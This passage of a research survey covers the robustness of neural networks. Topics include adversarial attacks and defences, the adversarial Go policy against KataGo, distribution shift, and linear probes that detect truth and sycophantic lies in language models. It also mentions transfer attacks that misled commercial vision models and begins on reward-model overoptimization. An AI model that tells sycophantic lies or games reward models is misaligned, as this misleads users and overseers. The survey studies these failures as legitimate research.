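*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) was the most direct attempt to turn the argument into a working defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan first altered a photograph of a dog so that a 152-layer network classified it as a car. Simple classifiers attached to the earlier layers still mostly classified it as a dog, and the probability of "car" rose only in the last few layers. Attacks aimed at the early or middle layers also mainly affected the layers they targeted. Some of the network's features therefore survived when others failed.

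Their defence combines predictions from the network's layers by vote. It also gives the network four copies of each image at different resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour. An attacker would have to find one change that works at every resolution and in every layer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan knew that an attacker can sway an ordinary average by concentrating on one voter. Suppose nine voters score "dog" 1 point above "car", and an attacked tenth scores "car" 10 points above "dog". "Car" wins the average. Their method, CrossMax, first subtracts each voter's highest score from all of that voter's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across voters from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes the median for each class, or the third-highest score when the voters are layers. In the example, the median is 0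 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so "dog" wins and the tenth voter's extreme score has no effect. On ten separately trained networks, with attacks limited to 4/255, the full method raised robust accuracy from 4% to 22%. At 8/255, a plain average of the ten had a robust accuracy of about zero.

Combining resolutions, layers and three copies of the system gave a reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes. The best results at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%, both from networks that, unlike this system, were trained on attacked images. Attacks without a size limit turned a blank picture into something recognisable as the target class, instead of the usual noise.

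Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of the defense's robustness came from the difficulty of finding attacks. The random changes and the CrossMax vote made the error vary so sharply that its local slope no longer pointed towards the nearest mistake, a problem called gradient masking. To check this, they rebuilt the last layer so that every image was certain to have a successful attack nearby, and the original test procedure found attacks for only 60% of the images.

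They then attacked the released version of the defence in stages, each adding to the one before. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A longer search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that averages the votes, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the slope over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
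| More steps and a different measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second strong attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 images from each collection, and could not test the larger models behind the highest reported figures because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Zhang and colleagues also had to correct their own evaluation after Fort discovered a bug in the first version that allowed changes ten times too large.

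The layers had seemed to fail separately because each attack targeted only some of them. When an attack targeted the combined vote of all the layers, it usually found a change that misled enough of them at once. Searching for the highest score produced pictures people could recognise, as optimists about learned concepts expect, but tiny changes could still fool the classifier.

### Training on attacked images

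Adversarial training takes the opposite approach and removes the fragile features instead of adding more features. The network trains on the worst version of each image that an attacker can find:

minimise over the weights: average of [maximum over δ of error(x + δ)]

Each training step requires several search steps to find those versions. With the usual ten search steps, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and colleagues observe that stronger attacks have eventually broken nearly every other defence of this practical kind, though some methods offer mathematical guarantees.

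Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10 and raised the best robust accuracy from 71% to 74%. They also trained networks of many sizes and used the results to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with this approach. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

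In a small study, people scored only about 90% on images built to fool the best network. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this to attacks that change what an image shows, so its original label no longer fits. Part of the gap between the network's score of 74% and a perfect score is therefore not a failure of the network.

The record has changed little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the public ranking RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations of each feature around its average. In tests with a different attack, this method raised robust accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2% and barely changed ordinary accuracy.

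Robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. The record model classifies 93.6% of unattacked photographs correctly, while the best ordinary model manages 99.5%, so the robust one makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that the robust models were less accurate in almost every case. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, their accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where the ranking allows changes only half as large, the average difference was 8.5 points. The models' training also differed in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training exactly.

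### When attacks on networks fool people

If adversarial training works by removing patterns that people can't see, attacks on the resulting networks should start to look meaningful. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an adversarially trained digit classifier that fits this prediction. It withstood changes until they were large enough to alter the digit itself. The attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7.

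Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, trained classifiers to withstand small changes to photographs, then searched for larger changes that would make these classifiers switch to a chosen class. The changes measured up to 30 on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered photographs for up to 0.8 seconds also tended to report the new class. Random changes of the same size did not affect their answers, and changes computed on ordinary classifiers did not have the strong, specific effect of those computed on the robust classifiers.

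This is the best evidence that the weakness isn't inherent in distributed representations. A robust network still uses them, but its remaining errors are more like human errors. It also suggests that people aren't an infallible standard, since small changes in the right direction can shift their judgement too. Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that every picture can be changed this way, and a glimpse of less than a second gives people little chance to correct a first impression. A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* was less hopeful, concluding that adversarial training merely teaches networks to discount particular features and leaves the underlying problem in place.

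### A superhuman Go program

Attacks can be studied clearly in Go because the rules decide who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The opponent did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

A player captures a connected group of stones by surrounding it. The attacking program encouraged KataGo to form a closed ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training of the attacking program, and a human expert learned to win with it unaided.

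This is an abrupt failure on a whole class of inputs by a system that plays superbly on average. Cyclic groups seldom decide games between strong players, so ordinary game results did not reveal the failure.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a version of KataGo that had been trained on hand-made cyclic positions, put another through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced the usual network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the cyclic one. The weakness therefore appeared in more than one network design, and training against examples of it did not teach the general rule.

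Retraining was not enough, even though the rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who wins, so nobody had to guess which attacks were possible or which answers were correct.

### Does it matter if nobody is searching?

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis gives two reasons to care about the errors a search can find, even in a classifier that works on every photograph its users take. First, many real systems receive inputs from untrusted people. Second, and more fundamentally, a network that classifies a great many obvious non-birds as birds has not learned what its designers meant by "bird", even if nobody ever shows it one of those images.

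The second answer matters less to someone who only needs a network to count birds in a nature reserve. Random noise almost never produces the rare combinations of pixels that an attacker finds, and a Go player who studies ordinary games with KataGo may never encounter a dangerous ring of stones. It is more useful for these users to know how often errors coincide on the inputs they actually receive, which robust accuracy doesn't measure.

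It is hard to be sure that nobody is searching for an attack. Because attacks transfer, someone can search on a public model and use the result against a private one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used this method to build images that misled large commercial models able to read pictures. People can also learn an attack and use it without a computer, as they could with the cyclic strategy once the program had found it. A system that searches for whatever a learned concept rates most highly is running the same kind of search as an attacker, even if nobody intends an attack.

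Davis's critics and defenders can agree on all of this and still disagree about where to spend effort. Engstrom and colleagues accept that small pixel changes are a very small part of the changes networks should withstand, and protection against them doesn't always carry over to other changes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on photographs with added fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

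## Natural shifts in benchmarks and in deployed systems

Natural shifts, such as fog, a new camera or another hospital's equipment, occur without anyone trying to make a network fail. Under many of them, accuracy falls by a moderate amount that researchers can predict from the network's accuracy on familiar inputs. But the prediction concerns averages, and some networks that are highly accurate at the hospitals they trained on do no better than guessing at a new one.

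### Corruptions in graded steps

The standard test of gradual decline in image classifiers is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Unlike adversarial attacks, these corruptions are not tailored to the network being tested.

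To score a network on one corruption, they added up its error rates at the five levels, E₁ to E₅, and divided by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. A second score first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images:

relative corruption error = [(E₁ − E_clean) + … + (E₅ − E_clean)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

This relative score measures how far a network's accuracy falls from its level on clean photographs. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean photographs, and AlexNet misclassified 43.5%. On corrupted photographs, ResNet-50's error rate averaged 77% of AlexNet's, ranging from 57% for changes in brightness to 89% for blur like that from frosted glass. ResNet-50 was more accurate under every corruption, but its relative score was no better than AlexNet's, and perhaps slightly worse.

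Both scores add up the error rates at the five levels, so neither shows whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. A network with error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% has the same total as one with 30, 30, 30, 70 and 90%, although the second network's error rate jumps between the third and fourth levels.

The spacing of the severity levels is also a convention. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) simulated six sensor faults and, before testing any model, set their levels by how much each fault changed the images. Even so, the highest level of a sensor fault was often harsher than the highest level of a natural corruption, so levels are comparable only within one type.

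In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy visibly declined from level 3 of 5 under one type of noise and from level 4 under another. The jury arithmetic predicts a plateau followed by a decline when noise weakens many features together, but five levels are too few to distinguish a steep decline from a sudden drop. *CNS-Bench* provides better evidence for that distinction because it recorded the failure points of individual images.

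### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a more general pattern by comparing models. They trained more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on familiar and on shifted data. They converted each accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p), its position on a bell curve in standard deviations, and plotted the two values for each model against each other. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line.

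Models did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. On one collection of photographs, the same line fitted neural networks of many designs, simple methods that look up the most similar training images, and models trained on as little as 1% of the data. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
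| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made in much the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test photographs with added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places (networks first trained on ImageNet) | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places (networks trained from scratch) | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test photographs with added random noise | 0.44 |

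Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the inputs have mean μy and a spread of σ in every direction. A linear classifier measures how far an input extends along some direction θ of length 1, so it is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies the signal by α and the spread by γ, and adds a displacement of βΔ to μ, where Δ is a random direction. The classifier's accuracy becomes

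Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / γσ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero and the displacement has almost no effect. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, accuracy of 95% on familiar inputs falls to about 87.5% on shifted inputs, and accuracy of 80% falls to about 72%.

The line compares different models under one shift, so it doesn't show how a single model declines as a shift gets worse. According to the formula, that decline is gradual. Accuracy falls from 95% to 79% if the signal stays the same while the spread doubles, and to 66% if the spread doubles again.

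This reassuring result depends on the shift being unrelated to the classifier, so that its effects on many features cancel, as those of random noise do. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can break down when someone who knows the models picks Δ. Even without an adversary, it can break down if the shift increases the spread more in some directions than in others. Random noise is equally strong in every direction, but photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. When the researchers shaped the noise to vary as the photographs do, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

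### Effective robustness and broader training data

The line also provides a baseline for judging robustness. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new data, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to introduce effective robustness, which they define as

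ρ = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts

A model that does better on new data only because it is more accurate in general therefore scores zero.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. A model's robustness to artificial changes such as noise and attacks was at best a weak guide to its robustness to natural shifts. Under natural shifts, most models' accuracy fell close to a line predicted from their accuracy on the standard test set. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and even their gains over the line were small on a new test set that closely imitated ImageNet's. On that set, a network trained on 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above the line and some trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above it, but one trained on 300 million images scored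 0.23 points below it.

Effective robustness isn't enough by itself, because a training method can produce it while lowering accuracy on the shifted data. On one set of video frames that look alike to people, adversarially trained networks scored an average of 6.7 points above the line, but adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs containing only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. If models' errors were independent, a model that is right on 70% of ordinary photographs would have been right on about 70% of these too. As in the multi-version programming experiment, some inputs were hard for almost every system.

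CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, brought larger gains. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, so it needs no training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that this approach closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts.

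CLIP's developers then fitted a new linear classifier to its features, using ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 2.8 points on sketches and 3.8 points on a set of objects photographed in varied scenes. The features were the same in both versions, so the loss came from how the new classifier weighted them. In the Waterbirds result, by contrast, new last-layer weights made a network more robust.

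*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the choice of training images, rather than the number of images, the use of language or the training objective. Consistent with this, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that versions of CLIP trained on captioned ImageNet photographs were not robust, while versions trained on any of six other collections were.

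A plausible explanation is that varied training images make shortcuts less useful, because a background or texture that predicts the class in one collection predicts it less well across many collections.

Training on broad data helps much less with inputs unlike anything in that data. The original CLIP recognised only 88% of handwritten digits in a standard collection, and a simple linear classifier applied to the pixels did better. Its developers searched the training data and found almost no images resembling those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep networks and instead relies on its training data covering nearly everything, an assumption they called naive.

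### Averages that conceal failures

The hypothetical bobcat detector has a real counterpart. Salaudeen and colleagues trained nearly 3,000 models to recognise wildlife at three camera sites and tested them at a fourth. Across all the new photographs, models that did better at the familiar sites also tended to do better at the new one (correlation 0.89). On a selected group of 1,000 photographs, about a sixth of the total, they tended to do worse (correlation −0.77). This group included bobcats partly hidden from view or photographed in infrared, while the remaining photographs included bobcats in the centre of the picture in daylight.

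The overall figure can hide such a group. Suppose model A gets 90% of the daylight photographs right and 40% of the infrared ones, while model B gets 75% and 50%. If 30% of the photographs are infrared, A scores 75% overall and B scores 67.5%. A looks better under the shift, although it does worse on the infrared photographs, which differ most from its training data.

The search that revealed the reversal in chest X-rays also found such groups in other collections. The table lists the largest of these groups with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

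| Task | Source of the new inputs | New inputs | Size of reversed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue | An unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Comments involving other social groups | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Recognising wildlife | A new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | A different photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 |
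| Recognising objects in different styles | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

These groups are not just the hardest inputs. When the researchers selected the inputs that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero instead of negative. Choosing the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, didn't reveal the reversals either. The chest X-ray result was weaker but still held when the models used for the search differed in design from those used for the test.

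All the models still beat chance on the selected tumour images, but some scored near or below chance on the selected wildlife images, which is an abrupt failure on a class of inputs.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a cue can help on most new data and still be misleading. A broad test set may contain the same misleading links as the training data, so a model can exploit them and still appear robust. In the chest X-rays, the selected group contained a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, and higher average performance elsewhere would not help those patients.

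### A new hospital

A network that reads medical images can gain accuracy by recognising which hospital a scan came from. Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 80% of patients have a disease, and half from one where 20% do. If the two hospitals use different scanners, a network that identifies only the scanner can be right 80% of the time. At a third hospital with another scanner, that rule doesn't help predict who has the disease.

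Differences in equipment can also affect the features that a network uses to detect the disease itself. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently, the task is to tell whether a small patch contains a tumour. Miller and colleagues trained models that all had 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, but whose accuracy at an unseen hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

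Neither averaging each model's results over ten training runs nor training on ImageNet first removed this variation. Strong random alterations to the training images, such as colour changes, are a common way to discourage reliance on such details. They reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the similarity of images from one hospital might contribute to the variation in accuracy. When they artificially expanded a few CIFAR-10 test images into many slightly different copies, the models' accuracy became much more variable, because a model is likely to get near-copies all right or all wrong. If errors on 1,000 patches had a correlation of 0.1, the patches would measure accuracy only about as precisely as ten independent ones. One change in staining could therefore affect a large share of a hospital's patients.

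Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, kept their features fixed and retrained only the last layer, for between one and ten rounds. Within nearly every network, the versions that were slightly more accurate on images from the training hospitals tended to be less accurate on images from the new hospital.

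They also trained 24 last layers at a time, with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. Some of these layers were less accurate at the familiar hospitals but more accurate at the new one, although the features available to them had not changed. The network had therefore already computed useful evidence to which ordinary training gave too little weight, as in the experiments with planted cues.

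Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these reversals because they compared too narrow a range of models. When the team kept only the models trained for ten rounds and combined all ten networks in one plot, the downward trend disappeared. They found reversals to varying degrees in four of five other collections, including Waterbirds.

Errors in the training labels are one possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can together make accuracy on new data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. In this setting, having many irrelevant features worsens the problem because a model can use them to fit the noise.

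None of these accuracy figures proves that a particular network identified the hospital instead of the disease. A network might have learned to detect tumours and still fail because a new stain changes how they look. People can't always settle the question by inspecting the images. Salaudeen and colleagues mention systems that predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, using features nobody has yet been able to see.

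### Driverless cars at a construction closure

In November 2026, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that "recurring incursions" into construction zones posed an imminent hazard. The new incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar ones on May 18.

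Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

On average, Waymo's cars have a much better safety record than human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. Together, the 82% and the 841 imply roughly 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

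Even the independent average combines very different results from different cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

The crash figures and the incursions are compatible. Active freeway closures probably make up a tiny share of the miles the cars drive, so the cars could handle them badly without changing the average much. Entering a closure without hitting anything also doesn't count as a crash.

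The Burlingame incident, in which three cars entered one closure, may be a case of many copies failing in the same way. Cars that run the same software and encounter nearly the same scene are likely to make the same decision, so this outcome is much more likely than if their errors were independent.

However, the DMV's stated reasons describe what the cars did, not why they did it. Public reports don't establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closure, recognised it but planned a route through it, or relied on an outdated map. They also don't establish whether one car followed another, or whether the closure's markings would have confused a human driver. If an outdated map was to blame, the incident would reveal little about how the cars' networks represent a construction zone, though it would still be an example of a common cause.

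### Missing shifts and missing counts

Benchmarks cover only some of the shifts that a system may meet. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that an earlier project, NICO++, measured how far several datasets differed from their training data and found only a narrow range of differences. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks leave out the harmful shifts in misleading cues they are supposed to test. If so, accuracy on the line may partly reflect which shifts researchers chose.

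The need for reliable labels narrows the choice of test sets further. Taori and colleagues used natural test sets whose labels people had carefully checked, so that an ideal classifier would lose little or no accuracy. This makes the comparison fair, but it tends to exclude borderline cases, where people disagree about the label.

It is hard to tell which data are new to a model trained on much of the web. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on their reversed groups without training them on the task, and found strongly positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against treating this as a sign of robustness, because the models may have trained on both sets, or may never have seen images like those in either.

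Reports from deployed systems involve real conditions, but they seldom include the cases that went well or nearly went wrong. To understand how the cars fail at closures, we would need to know how many closures they met, how many they avoided, and what the ones they entered had in common. News reports of ten incursions might look the same whether these were rare, isolated errors among a million closures or happened at the only ten closures with a certain layout, which would mean that the cars could not handle that layout at all.

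## Truth, good answers and good conduct in language models

A language model has to learn truth, good answers and good conduct from text and people's judgements, because these concepts have no particular appearance, unlike the bobcats and tumours in the image experiments. They still fail in much the same ways as visual concepts. Some changes weaken them gradually, while others reverse them on a whole class of inputs.

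### Reading truth from activations

To find out whether a language model's activity encodes truth, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, record the activity at one layer, usually at the final full stop, and train a linear probe on it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average activity, which leaves a vector h for each statement, and look for weights w such that

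estimated chance that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. They call w the truth direction. The language model itself doesn't change.

The usual score for a probe, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0.

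In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to separate true from false statements on one topic and tested them on others. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Plausible wording doesn't explain this, because probes they trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than guessing on some sets of statements.

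Checks like these are necessary because a probe can score well for the wrong reason. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that a score is evidence of a hidden quantity only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline score achievable from the directly stated information. A change in conditions can raise that baseline, so a probe may score higher on new inputs while its score is weaker evidence.

### New phrasings, tasks and formats

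Inserting the word "not" can reverse a probe's output. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are both true, but only the first links two closely associated names. If a probe's score is truth plus twice the association, each counted as +1 or −1, the first sentence scores +3 and the second scores −1.

| Statement | Truth | Association | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
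| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 1 |

This probe classifies every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 ranked those statements almost perfectly but scored close to 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both. Marks and Tegmark had found that training on statements together with their opposites helps, because the association then no longer predicts the label.

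Probes can also fail in another way when questions get harder. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's activity did contain evidence about the longer lists, but in a different direction. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts changed the truth direction, leaving it almost at right angles to the old one.

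*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that truth directions transfer well from single statements to short conversations, but very poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison. They trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four types, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. The probes failed abruptly on this class of inputs, which matters because flattery is a likely reason for a chatbot to say something false.

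A single probe trained on every type did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues then removed that probe's direction from the model's activity, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions, at right angles to one another, each separated truth from falsehood across all the types. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly found that removing directions one after another didn't uniformly erase the signal of deception, which suggests that the representation is partly distributed.

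So truth has the spare features that the argument from many features requires. These features didn't protect the probes trained on ordinary facts, because those probes relied on a combination that worked only for the lies in their training data. The Waterbirds networks had the same problem before their last layers were retrained.

Ying and colleagues compared the directions of pairs of probes, giving more weight to the dimensions in which the activity varies most. This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. But calculating it requires a probe trained on the new type of lie, so engineers can't use it to predict failures on types of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

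Choosing a probe for a known type of lie helps. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the best single deception probe improved on a baseline by 0.032, while the best probe for each type of deception, picked afterwards, improved on it by 0.108.

### Does the information itself fade?

When a probe fails on new text, either the model no longer separates true from false there, or the separation lies in a direction the probe doesn't measure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an extreme case. A probe trained only where a model answered truthfully scored 0.006 where the model had learned to lie, while a probe trained on both situations scored 1.000 on the same activity.

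Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to measure the information itself by training a new probe on each altered version of the text. They altered the text with typos, stray punctuation, the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, negation and translation. They tested ten models and more than 2,000 probes, and used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model.

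On simple statements in their original form, every type of probe tested on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. As typos, punctuation and word order made the text less familiar, the scores fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity, so the representation of truth degrades gradually under these changes. Negation made no difference to the fresh non-linear probes, which supports the view that earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes rather than the model.

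Translation into French and Spanish did not fit the pattern. It barely changed perplexity but lowered the scores more than the other changes did. A program produced the translations, so translation errors may explain some of the drop. Still, perplexity can fail to predict the effect of a different language even when it predicts the effect of typos.

Haller and colleagues also found that representations of truth degraded just as fast on exam questions that the model normally answers correctly, so a good exam score did not indicate a robust representation. The effect of model size depends on the method. With the non-linear probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined the fastest, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B hardly declined at all. When the researchers asked the models whether each statement was true, larger models were slightly more robust.

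These alterations are artificial, and heavy typos can make a sentence hard for anyone to understand, so some loss of accuracy is reasonable. The experiment is better evidence of how accuracy declines than of how often users will encounter the decline.

### Steering along a concept's direction

If a concept corresponds to one direction, adding that direction to a model's activity should strengthen the concept on every input. This is the idea behind steering. To build a steering vector, researchers take pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the answer shows some behaviour, such as honesty, and average the differences in activity:

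s = average of (activity with the behaviour − activity without it)

While the model runs, they add λs to one layer, where λ sets the strength. They then measure how much more the model favours the answer that shows the behaviour.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on 40 sets of questions with two models. For several behaviours, steering pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of constructing the pairs on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Every way worked on average, but the average effect, like average accuracy, hid failures. About a third of inputs moved in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

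Part of the explanation is a bias towards particular answer labels. Tan and colleagues found that some steering vectors worked much better when the desired answer was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B. They had balanced the labels when building the vectors, so the bias didn't come from an unequal number of As and Bs. Steering also tended to work less well when they changed the prompt's instructions, although behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt usually remained easier to steer than others.

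Braun and colleagues traced much of the remaining difference to whether the individual differences in activity point roughly the same way as their average. Steering works well when they do and less well when they scatter, because the average then describes few of them. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) confirmed the link in six models and 38 sets of questions. They divided the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the total variance within the groups, and this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked.

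They also built artificial data in which they knew the true direction. In these data, the ratio closely tracked how near the steering vector was to that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), but had almost no relation to how much the features' directions overlapped. That makes superposition a less likely explanation for unreliable steering than for adversarial examples, at least in artificial data of this kind.

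A direction that detects a concept well may steer a model poorly. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most directions specific to one type of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general truth direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can use but that plays no part in producing the model's answers.

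As the steering strength λ grows, a model's average behaviour can change smoothly, but on a large minority of inputs its behaviour changes in the wrong direction.

### Good answers and the score that stands for them

A reward model is a network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Critics of the face example had this kind of search for high scores in mind when they argued over whether human value is fragile.

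Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search gets stronger. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised answers against the smaller models.

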